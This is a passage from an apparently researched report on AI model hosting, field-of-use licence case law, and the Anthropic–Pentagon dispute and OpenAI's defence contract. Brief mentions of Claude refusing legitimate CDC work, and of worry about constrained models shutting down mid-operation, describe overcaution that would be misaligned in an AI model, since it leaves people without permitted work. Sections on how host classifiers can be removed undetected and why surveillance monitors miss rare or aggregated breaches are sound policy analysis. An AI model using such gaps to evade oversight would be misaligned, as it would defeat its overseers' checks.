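Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand and that the faults were accidental. The appearance of Thai words in English answers supports this, since a company trying to save money would have little reason to add them. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had again blamed technical faults for complaints about quality, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code.

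The episode also shows that the developer's own service can be an unreliable reference. An auditor who compared Bedrock with Anthropic's service at the end of August might have found a difference and blamed Amazon, although Bedrock was closer to what Anthropic had intended. The fault on Bedrock was so rare that a test with 245 prompts would have had only about a one-in-three chance of including at least one misrouted request.

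Anthropic itself was slow to identify the faults. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not investigate until late in the month because its regular tests had missed the problem and the complaints looked like normal variation. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. By September 16, it had fixed the misrouting on its own service and on Google Cloud, but the fix was still rolling out on Bedrock.

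### Safeguards that leave no trace in the answers

An auditor who compares answers can't tell whether the host monitors its customers or keeps records as promised. How long a host keeps its logs, for example, doesn't affect the answers.

Classifiers are easier to check because they block requests, but these blocks can be hard to tell apart from refusals the model was trained to give. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's models' refusals of biology prompts followed a few standard patterns, and concluded that such results reflect how a model is accessed more than its weights. If a host removed a classifier, the model might still refuse many of the same prompts, and the overall refusal rate would fall only slightly. To detect the removal, an auditor would need prompts that the classifier blocks but the model would answer.

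Refusal rates also miss partial answers. Nine of the 18 models in RefusalBench partly complied with some biology requests that could serve either research or harm.

A developer needs the host's help to check the host's monitoring. Their contract could give the developer the right to inspect records, or the two companies could agree that a test account will behave suspiciously at some point. On Bedrock, the developer could then see whether Amazon's usual warning message arrived and how long it took. This would test the host's response to one kind of misuse, but the developer would still have to inspect the host's systems to learn how long the host keeps logs.

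### Open-weight models without their developers' classifiers

When another company hosts an open-weight model, the developer's refusal training normally comes with it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behavior varies less within a model family, even across sizes and generations, than between families. This suggests that refusal behavior comes mainly from the developer's training, so a host that runs the original weights with the right settings should get roughly the same refusals.

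A third-party host has the developer's classifiers only if the developer makes them available and the host installs them. Without them, nothing screens requests that get past the model's refusal training unless the host adds its own filters. Li and colleagues listed "safety wrappers" among the differences between hosts of the same model, but they measured things such as price, speed and reliability. Hosts have some reason not to add filters, because filters cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests from paying customers.

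The developer also has less power to respond to new misuse. If it trained a new classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, it would have to persuade every other host to install it. It can't see those hosts' traffic or close their customers' accounts.

How much a host's safeguards matter depends partly on the size of the model. A host's filters do little to stop someone who can run a small model such as gpt-oss-20b on a laptop, but the largest open-weight models need much more expensive equipment. When Moonshot tested its full set of checks, they took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Few individuals could run such a model at home, so a host's classifiers and account bans could stop many people who have no other way to use it.

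Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same open-weight model with and without its developer's classifiers. The usual audits wouldn't detect missing classifiers, because they compare the host with the published weights, which don't include them. A host with no classifiers could therefore get a perfect result. An auditor would have to send harmful prompts to both the host and the developer's own service to find out which safeguards the host's customers have lost.

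## Field-of-use licences in the American courts

Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to attack other people's networks, but that ban is a contract term, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. The owner of a patent or copyright can sue anyone who infringes it, including a stranger. For more than a century, companies have tried to use these rights to control how people use their products after distributing them. They commonly do this through a field-of-use restriction, a licence term that permits use for some purposes and not others. A usage policy is much the same, allowing most uses of a model and banning a few, such as developing weapons.

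American courts have enforced some of these restrictions against third parties and refused to enforce others. The leading cases are about amplifiers, computer chips, toner cartridges, model trains and a video game, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

### Amplifiers for cinemas

In the 1930s, a group of companies pooled patents on amplifiers that worked equally well in cinemas and in home radios. The group gave two companies, including Western Electric, exclusive rights to the commercial market, and licensed about fifty manufacturers to supply the home market. One of these manufacturers, the American Transformer Company, was licensed to sell amplifiers only for amateur, experimental and broadcast radio reception, but it made some for cinemas and sold them to General Talking Pictures, which supplied cinema equipment. Both companies knew the licence did not allow this.

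In *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court held that both the manufacturer and the buyer of patented amplifiers had infringed the patents. The manufacturer had gone outside its licence, so the Court treated it as if it had none. Because the buyer knew the sale was outside the licence, it was in no better position than if it had made the amplifiers itself. The licence's restriction on use therefore bound the buyer, even though the buyer had never agreed to it.

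The Court deliberately decided no more than it had to, leaving open whether a patent owner could restrict someone who had bought an amplifier through ordinary channels, and whether a notice attached to the product would be enough.

Justice Black dissented. He pointed out that the amplifiers were a standard type with many uses, and that General Talking Pictures owned them. If it had changed its mind after the purchase and never put them in a cinema, he argued, the two companies could hardly have been infringers because of what they intended at the time of sale. His objection applies with more force to a language model, which is the same product whether the customer wants a poem or a computer virus. Someone would have to find out the buyer's purpose before applying a rule that depends on it.

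### Chips and toner cartridges

The main obstacle to controlling later buyers is exhaustion, the rule that an authorised sale ends the patent or copyright owner's control over that item. In 1873, the Supreme Court rejected a patent holder's attempt to restrict where people could use patented coffin lids. But in 1912 it let the maker of a copying machine require buyers to use only the maker's ink and paper, provided they had notice of the requirement. The Court overruled that decision five years later.

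The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.* (2008) resembled the distribution of AI models in one respect. LG, the patent owner, dealt with a large supplier, Intel, which dealt with everyone else. LG licensed Intel to make and sell chips that used LG's patents, but did not want Intel's customers to combine those chips with other companies' parts without paying LG as well. A separate agreement therefore required Intel to notify its customers that they had no licence for such combinations. Quanta, a computer manufacturer, received the notice and built computers with those combinations anyway.

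The Court ruled unanimously against LG. It found that Intel had full authority to sell its chips to anyone, including buyers who planned to combine them with other parts. Intel had promised only to send a notice, and under the agreement containing that promise, breaking it would not affect the patent licence. Because the sales were authorised, they exhausted LG's patent rights. The Court distinguished the amplifier case because the manufacturer there had no authority to make the sale. It left open whether LG could have sued for breach of contract, since LG had not brought that claim.

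The two cases differ mostly in drafting. The 1938 licence limited what the manufacturer could sell and for what purpose, while LG's agreement only required Intel to pass on a warning. A developer that wants its restrictions to bind later users should therefore limit the host's right to supply the model, not just ask the host to show customers a usage policy. The host may well refuse. Intel would have had little reason to accept a licence that turned an ordinary sale into an infringement because of the customer's plans, and a cloud company with many thousands of customers has even less reason to accept one.

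Lexmark tried a direct agreement with its customers. It sold toner cartridges for laser printers at about 20% off to people who agreed to use each cartridge once and return it only to Lexmark. A microchip was meant to prevent reuse. Other companies got hold of the empty cartridges, bypassed the chip, and refilled and sold them. These companies had no such agreement with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement.

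In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lexmark exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge the moment it sold it. Lexmark's agreements might well be enforceable against the customers who signed them, but not against the companies that later acquired the cartridges. The Court reached the same result for cartridges sold abroad, with Justice Ginsburg dissenting on that point.

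The Court kept the amplifier rule for licensees, reasoning that a patent owner who grants a licence gives up rights rather than goods, and may give up only some of them. Michaels (2017), in the law review response *Impression Products v. Lexmark*, showed that the result can be odd. If Lexmark had licensed another company to make the cartridges and sell them only for single use, and that company had knowingly sold some to a refiller, Lexmark's patent rights would survive. Lexmark could perhaps sue even later buyers who had never heard of the restriction. A patent owner might therefore keep more control by selling through a restricted licensee than by selling the same product itself. Michaels also found it unclear how much would depend on what the licensee knew about the buyer's plans.

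### Conditions and promises in copyright licences

Developers rely more on copyright and contract than on patents to protect language models. Two appeals courts have had to decide where the boundary between copyright and contract lies.

A copyright owner who licenses a work normally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement. If the licensee breaks a promise in the licence, called a covenant, the owner can sue only for breach of contract. Other terms, called conditions, limit what the licence permits. A licensee who copies the work without meeting a condition has no licence for that copying and may infringe the copyright.

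The remedies for breach of contract and copyright infringement are very different. According to Google's *Contract and Copyright Remedies Available under Open Source Licenses*, contract damages generally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. For infringement, a court can award up to $150,000 per work, order the infringer to stop and impound copies. The difference matters for safety rules because if a customer uses Claude to attack a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the loss, and Anthropic might have trouble proving much loss of its own.

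In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit upheld a condition in the licence for free software used to program the chips in model trains. Robert Jacobsen led the group of volunteers who wrote the software. Their licence let anyone copy, modify and distribute it "provided that" they identified their changes and met certain other requirements. A company run by Matthew Katzer allegedly used some of the files in a commercial product without including the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the changes.

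The trial judge thought Jacobsen had at most a contract claim and refused to order Katzer to stop. The Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, disagreed and sent the case back. It explained that the words "provided that" usually create a condition under California law. It also rejected Katzer's argument that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the software away. The credits brought new contributors to the project, and a court would struggle to put a price on losing them. If Jacobsen could only claim damages, the licence's requirements might be worth nothing.

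The Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) makes it look much less promising for developers to respond by writing "provided that" before every rule in their usage policies. Blizzard runs World of Warcraft, an online game that then had ten million subscribers. Michael Donnelly's company, MDY, sold a program called Glider that played the early levels automatically while the customer was away. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. Blizzard received several hundred thousand complaints about them and spent $940,000 a year responding, and a trial court ordered MDY to pay $6.5 million.

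The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, rejected the copyright part of that judgment. MDY could be liable for helping players infringe only if the players themselves had infringed, and they had not. Nothing in Blizzard's terms made the players' licence depend on obeying the ban, so the ban was a covenant. Blizzard could have corrected this drafting mistake.

The court's other reason is a bigger problem for developers. The court required a connection between the broken term and one of the rights that copyright law gives an owner, such as copying, altering or distributing the work. Glider did none of these to Blizzard's software. The court did not accept that the copy a player's computer made in memory whenever the game ran was enough. If it were, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making the licence depend on it.

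The court borrowed an earlier case's example of a licence that lets someone make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes the copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads the ending only breaks the contract, because copyright law gives nobody a right over reading. Most of a usage policy resembles the ban on reading the ending. Asking a model for help with a weapon, for example, does not copy the model, even though it may be far worse than copying it.

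The Ninth Circuit still upheld MDY's liability under a separate law on defeating technical locks. It also sent back for trial the claim that MDY had interfered with Blizzard's contracts with players.

### Who has agreed to what

Suppose a software company builds an assistant on Claude and runs it through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic has a contract with Amazon, Amazon has one with the software company, and the software company has one with its users.

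According to ConductAtlas, AWS's service terms bring in each developer's conditions through a clause providing that "by using a third-party model, you agree to the applicable terms". AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says those terms can include a licence agreement from the model's seller. The software company may therefore have a direct agreement with the developer even though it pays Amazon. The same clause applies to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also describe Anthropic as offering services through Bedrock, which supports the view that Anthropic has its own relationship with the customer.

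When AWS enabled Bedrock's models by default in October 2025, customers still had to submit a one-time usage form before using Anthropic's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). This further safeguard helps with screening and might also be useful in court. The amplifier case depended on what the seller and buyer knew, and a customer who lied about its plans could not easily claim to have misunderstood the restriction. But the form covers only the company that opens the account, not the users of its assistant.

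The software company has to pass the rules on to those users. Hyland, which sells document-management software, does this by reference. Its *Additional AI Terms* (2026) make models supplied through Bedrock subject to AWS's service terms and any applicable third-party model terms, and link to both. Hyland therefore doesn't have to rewrite its contract whenever a developer changes its policy, but a user has to follow the links and work out which developer's terms apply to find out what the rules are.

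| Agreement | What is publicly known | What would help the developer most |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | Contract not published | Amazon may supply the model only with its classifiers running, and only to customers who accept the usage policy |
| Amazon and the software company | AWS's terms, which include the developer's | The company must bind its users to the same limits and suspend those who break them |
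| The software company and its user | The company's own terms | The limits themselves, and a statement that Anthropic may enforce them |
| Anthropic and the user | Usually no agreement | An agreement that the user accepts directly |

If one agreement in a chain of contracts is loose, stricter terms elsewhere in the chain can't make up for it. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) required customers to follow its usage policy but only to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users follow it. A software company could therefore show its users the rules, investigate complaints, and still comply fully even if a user wrote malware with its assistant. Anthropic could not then sue the company for breach, and the user would have made no promise to Anthropic. Those terms are more than two years old, but it would be hard to get customers to accept a stricter duty, because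 few companies would guarantee the behaviour of thousands of strangers.

Amazon could also break its contract with Anthropic without making the software company an infringer. If Amazon had promised only to tell its customers about the usage policy and failed to, it would be in a similar position to Intel if Intel had never sent LG's notice. Anthropic could claim damages from Amazon, but the breach wouldn't make the customers' use of Claude an infringement. If Amazon's right to supply the model depended on the customer accepting the policy, Anthropic would have a stronger argument that Amazon had exceeded its licence by supplying a customer who hadn't. A powerful customer can also refuse a restriction altogether, which is what Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about.

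### Suing a user who signed nothing

If the user of the software company's assistant does something the policy forbids, Anthropic has surprisingly few claims of its own.

The developer can sue for breach of contract only if the user accepted its terms or if the software company's contract gave it the right to enforce them. American law allows two parties to give a third party that right if they make the intention reasonably clear. A link like Hyland's to the developer's terms makes it easier to argue that the user accepted the restrictions, but it is less certain whether the link also lets the developer sue.

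Copyright is even less useful here than it was for Blizzard. World of Warcraft players installed a copy of the game, but users of a hosted model never hold the weights, so they make no copy for a licence to permit or forbid. A patent might cover the way a model works, and Anthropic could in theory limit Amazon's patent licence to permitted uses. But the buyer in the amplifier case was liable because both buyer and seller knew the sale was forbidden, and Amazon usually would not know that a customer wanted help with a crime.

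A claim for interfering with a contract fits middlemen better than users. MDY sold players a tool for breaking Blizzard's rules, and Microsoft accused the Storm-2139 network of interfering with its customers' agreements. A relay that pays people to open Claude accounts and hand them over does something similar. The relay's customers are harder to hold liable for interference if they do not know that a contract forbids the resale.

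Anthropic's ban on distillation by competitors is a field-of-use restriction, but it may not bind a competitor that buys Claude's answers from a relay's records, because that competitor may never have agreed to it. A copyright claim might also fail. The competitor doesn't copy Claude's weights, and the answers may not be protected because American copyright law requires a human author. Anthropic could sue whoever opened the account, if it could find the real person behind the false details.

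Anthropic can cut off the software company's account without going to court, and this works even against users who have signed nothing. But Anthropic would probably hesitate to do so over one person's misconduct.

### Whether hosted access is a sale

Lexmark lost because selling its cartridges exhausted its patent rights in them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell nothing comparable when a customer uses a hosted model, because the customer receives no copy of the model to reuse or resell. Exhaustion should therefore not arise between the host and its customers. This advantage over Lexmark comes from keeping the product rather than from writing better terms.

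The weights that Amazon runs on Bedrock are a harder case, because a copy passes from one company to another. The Ninth Circuit decides whether a software user is a licensee or an owner of a copy by considering whether the copyright owner specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts transfers, and imposes notable restrictions on use. Under this test, World of Warcraft players did not own their copies, although they had bought them in the ordinary sense. Anthropic would be very unlikely to let Amazon resell Claude's weights to a third party, so Amazon is very probably a licensee too. The U.S. Supreme Court left room for such arrangements in Lexmark's case by distinguishing a licence from a sale.

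Some lawyers are less comfortable with that distinction. Gomulkiewicz argued in *Is the License Still the Product?* that the Lexmark decision casts doubt on more than twenty years of cases enforcing software licences. It seems strange that a company cannot control a cartridge by attaching conditions to the sale, but can control a program on a disc by calling the sale a licence. A court that accepted this argument might treat a customer who pays once and keeps the software forever as an owner, regardless of how the agreement is worded.

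Even then, hosted models would be fairly safe. A developer's agreement with a cloud company is a continuing relationship, with payments that depend on use and new versions every few months, so it looks much less like a sale than a deal for a boxed program does. The argument would matter more to a developer that supplied a bank with its own permanent copy of a model for a single fee. If a court saw that as a sale, the bank could presumably pass the copy on to a new owner who had signed no agreement with the developer.

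### Open-weight licences

No American court seems to have settled whether the developer of an open-weight model owns a copyright in the weights. The usual copyright rules protect the code that trains and runs a model, but a computer works out the weights from data, and a court might decide that no human wrote them. Developers can reply that their staff chose the data, designed the model and adjusted its training, much as a photographer chooses a subject and sets up a camera.

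If weights have no copyright, an open-weight licence is only a contract as far as the weights are concerned. Someone who clicks "accept" on the developer's website is bound by it. But if that person breaches the licence by posting a copy elsewhere, people who download that copy without agreeing to anything may be free to use it as they like. Jacobsen's argument would not help the developer, because a licence condition limits permission to do something that copyright law otherwise forbids, and copyright law would not protect the weights.

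Meta's licences for its Llama models contain some of the best-known use limits. They incorporate a policy that bans uses including military applications and weapons development, and they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. The licence grants broad rights to copy and modify the model, and a separate clause provides that the user "must" follow the policy. That wording reads more like a promise, or covenant, than a condition. In *Sun v. Microsoft*, which Google's guide discusses, a court treated compatibility requirements as covenants partly because the licence grant did not depend on them.

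Even if Meta changed "must" to "provided that", the Ninth Circuit's reasoning might still protect someone who downloaded Llama lawfully and then asked it for help with a banned project. Meta could argue that running the model copies the weights into memory, but Blizzard lost with that argument. Courts elsewhere in the country aren't bound by the Ninth Circuit's rule, and one might see a military application of a language model as more serious than cheating at a game. But the rule concerns what copyright covers, so the seriousness of the misuse doesn't affect how it applies.

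Restrictions on modifying and distributing the model are more likely to be enforceable under copyright, if copyright protects the weights at all. Copyright law reserves both activities to the owner, and both were at issue in Jacobsen's case. A developer could let people retrain its model on condition that they do not deliberately remove its refusal training, or let them host it for others on condition that they install its classifiers. Someone who broke either condition would be modifying or distributing the work without permission, which is much closer to what Katzer did than to what Glider's users did.

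It is uncertain whether a court would care about the condition's safety purpose. Google's guide gives the example of an author who lets people redistribute a program only if they do ten push-ups for each copy. Distribution without the push-ups would go beyond the licence, but it would not obviously harm the economic interests that the Federal Circuit emphasized. A condition about classifiers is more sensible, and the developer could argue that unsafe copies damage its reputation and sales, much as Jacobsen lost contributors when credits were missing.

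Developers seem to have done little to test any of this in court. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said that such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it does not appear to have sued. Suing researchers in China in an American court would have been difficult, and a lawsuit could not have retrieved the model. Meta might also have had to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights, and losing on that point could have weakened other developers' claims as well.

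OpenAI mostly avoided the problem with its gpt-oss models by releasing them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use the software for any purpose. OpenAI gave up little that it could have enforced against private individuals, but more that it could have enforced against commercial hosts, which can be identified, have assets and give thousands of people access at once. A host that had agreed to run the developer's classifiers and quietly dropped them could face a contract claim whether or not copyright protected the weights, but the developer would first have to detect the breach.

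## Military use of Claude and OpenAI models under contract

The US Defense Department used Claude for about two years under a usage policy that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. In early 2026 the Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused and lost the Department as a customer. OpenAI then signed its own agreement with the Department and argued that its limits would be better enforced because it would run the safeguards itself.

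### How Claude reached classified systems

Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces and intelligence agencies, announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon in November 2024. Officials would use Claude through Palantir's software, which ran on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved for secret information.

The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through partners' platforms from March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also won a direct agreement worth up to $200 million that July. Judge Rita Lin's order is a good record of what Anthropic could see, because the government did not challenge most of Anthropic's evidence on this point.

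Claude Gov's monitoring gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or the prompts. Once a model was in place, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic had to train and supply a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Department tested before approving.

Apart from the model's own training, the main safeguard was the contract. The companies whose platforms carried Claude accepted a special usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit".

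A practical reason to leave out some of the commercial safeguards was that they could get in the way of government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. An analyst who studies weapons all day would presumably be refused far more often.

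### The break in February 2026

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's own AI platform. The Department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons by email. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law would not address either concern.

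The Department objected mainly to a company having any say at all. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. When he met Amodei on February 24, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company had expected officials to call it in real time for any exception to its limits. If he described the offer correctly, it was a bad one, because nobody can run a military operation that way. Amodei had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

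Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

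Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Department and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made each of them choose between selling to the Pentagon and offering Claude, and Anthropic could have lost its three largest outside distributors over two clauses in a contract with one customer. The order did some damage to Anthropic's business before a court intervened. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its civilian work with the Food and Drug Administration.

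In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a supplier of operational software. Lin's order does not name the supplier, but its description fits Palantir. Before the break, Amodei told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use. Since Anthropic saw no prompts, asking a partner was one of the few ways it could learn how the military was using its model, but the Department treated the question as a sign of hostility.

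### What the courts decided

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27, 2026, Lin struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. By then the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and they had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

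A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), a law blog post, summarizes the majority's view that the designation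 resulted from the company's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

Katsas's worry makes more sense for refusal training than for the two limits in dispute. A model trained to refuse can decline a request at a bad moment, as the CDC found. The two limits were bans in a usage policy, which cannot make software stop, and Anthropic had no other way to stop the software.

Outside lawyers have criticised the ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, even though Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors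 face more uncertainty.

The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argued that a supplier who can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even without meaning any harm, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. That is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. In the opening lines of its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the Department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The argument is a much weaker reason to stop a hospital-software company from using Claude because the company also sells to the Navy.

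On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on defence contracts, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

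### What OpenAI's agreement permits

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added new language on March 2. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reported that critics wondered why the Pentagon would suddenly agree to terms it had just rejected from Anthropic. The published text suggests that the Pentagon did not agree to those terms, because OpenAI accepted the phrase that Anthropic had refused. The Department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Other clauses describe particular uses.

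| Subject | What the published clauses forbid | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control | Cases where none of these requires human control |
| Other high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that the rules let a machine make |
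| Intelligence work | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, as consistent with the listed laws | Monitoring that those laws limit but allow |
| Domestic law enforcement | Any use that the law does not permit | Uses under exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing |
| Domestic surveillance (added March 2) | Intentional surveillance of US persons and nationals, including with data bought from companies | Collection that nobody intended |

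Most of these clauses forbid only what some other rule already forbids. OpenAI describes its limits more broadly, as "red lines", one of which is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract bans this only where human control is already required. The Department's main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires room for human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. The blogger drew337494 wrote in *Perfectly Transparent* that OpenAI was "not-quite prohibiting" the uses it objects to. The blogger's legal credentials are unknown, but this is a fair reading of the contract's text on weapons.

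The March amendment extends the surveillance ban to commercial data, such as the location histories that phone apps collect and brokers sell. The original clauses did not mention such data, and officials can often buy it without a warrant, so a ban on unlawful surveillance might not have covered it. However, the new language opens with "consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that this limits the ban to what the law already prohibits. It also covers only intentional surveillance, while part of Amodei's concern was that a model might collect more than anyone had asked for.

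OpenAI added that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. This may be the most dependable limit, because it is based on the customer's identity rather than its intentions. A host can check which agency holds an account, much as Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. But the restriction doesn't cover other parts of the military that also analyse intelligence.

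The law might also change. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published clauses only partly support this. They give a date for one rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and cite it for a requirement to test autonomous systems. Elsewhere they refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, and a court might well read those terms as the law and policy in force at the time of use. If so, the Department could widen what the contract allows by rewriting its own policy. Unpublished parts of the agreement may resolve this.

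### OpenAI's case against relying on a usage policy

OpenAI argued that its limits were more enforceable than Anthropic's had been because they did not depend on the contract alone. It said it would supply the models only through a cloud, keep control of its "safety stack", including classifiers it would run and update, and involve engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work. It wrote that other developers had reduced their safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies.

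On Anthropic's own evidence, that is a fairly accurate description of Claude Gov.

| | Claude Gov before the break | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with the clauses above |
| Classifiers | Scored prompts but could not intervene | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| What the developer sees | Neither prompts nor scores | Enough to verify that its limits hold |
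| Developer's staff | Answered the Department's feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and researchers "in the loop" |
| Control after deployment | None | Full discretion over the safety stack |

Anthropic had stricter rules, but OpenAI negotiated better means of enforcing its own. In a memo to his staff, which The Information published and Lin's order quotes, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of the public messaging about it "straight up lies". The memo shows his anger, but he reportedly wrote it on February 27, before OpenAI had published any clauses, so it is less useful as evidence of how the system works.

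OpenAI's claim to independent verification also depends on who runs the servers. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, citing The New York Times, noted that OpenAI was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government used. OpenAI's announcement does not name the host. If another company or the Department runs the classified cloud, OpenAI must rely on that host to keep the classifiers working, as Anthropic relies on Amazon for Bedrock. Cloud hosting and a security clearance are not enough to let a developer see what its customer does with a model. Claude Gov ran in a cloud and Anthropic had a clearance for Top Secret work, but Anthropic still could not read the prompts.

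### Whether a classifier can recognise forbidden surveillance

Most classifiers assess content, and a request for working attack code looks much the same whoever sends it. But limits on surveillance concern purpose, which a classifier may not be able to determine from the text of a request.

An analyst might give a model the location records of 40,000 phones and ask which of them were near two addresses on the same evening. The question and its correct answer are the same whether the phones belong to members of a foreign militia, which makes this ordinary intelligence work, or to people who attended a protest in Ohio, which makes it the domestic surveillance that OpenAI's contract forbids.

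A classifier could catch crude or careless breaches by looking for clues such as Ohio addresses, American phone numbers or lists of voters. But "US person" is a legal category that includes permanent residents and citizens living abroad, and phone records do not show anyone's immigration status. The classifier would also need to know how the Department had obtained the data and under what authority. The Department could attach that information to each request, but OpenAI would then be relying on the Department's own labels to check the Department's conduct.

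Monitoring is harder when breaches are rare. Suppose analysts send a million requests a day and 100 of them break the surveillance clause. A classifier that catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of lawful requests would raise about 10,100 flags a day, of which only 95 would be real breaches. Cleared staff would have to read more than 100 flagged requests to find each breach, and they could not judge many of those requests without knowing about the operation behind them. Access to secret information normally requires a need for it in one's work as well as clearance. OpenAI has not said how many people it will assign or what they may read.

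Requests that are lawful individually can also add up to forbidden surveillance. Officials might each ask about one American with a court's approval, and only someone who compared thousands of these requests would notice that the Department had built files on a whole town. Anthropic required Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days for much the same reason. OpenAI's announcement does not mention keeping records, so it is unclear whether its classifiers could look for such a pattern.

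Despite these limits, the classifiers can block content that OpenAI never wants its models to produce, and officials who know that someone else may review their requests will probably take more care. But the limits do mean that OpenAI overstated its case when it wrote that it was "confident" mass surveillance "cannot happen".

### Whether cloud hosting rules out weapons

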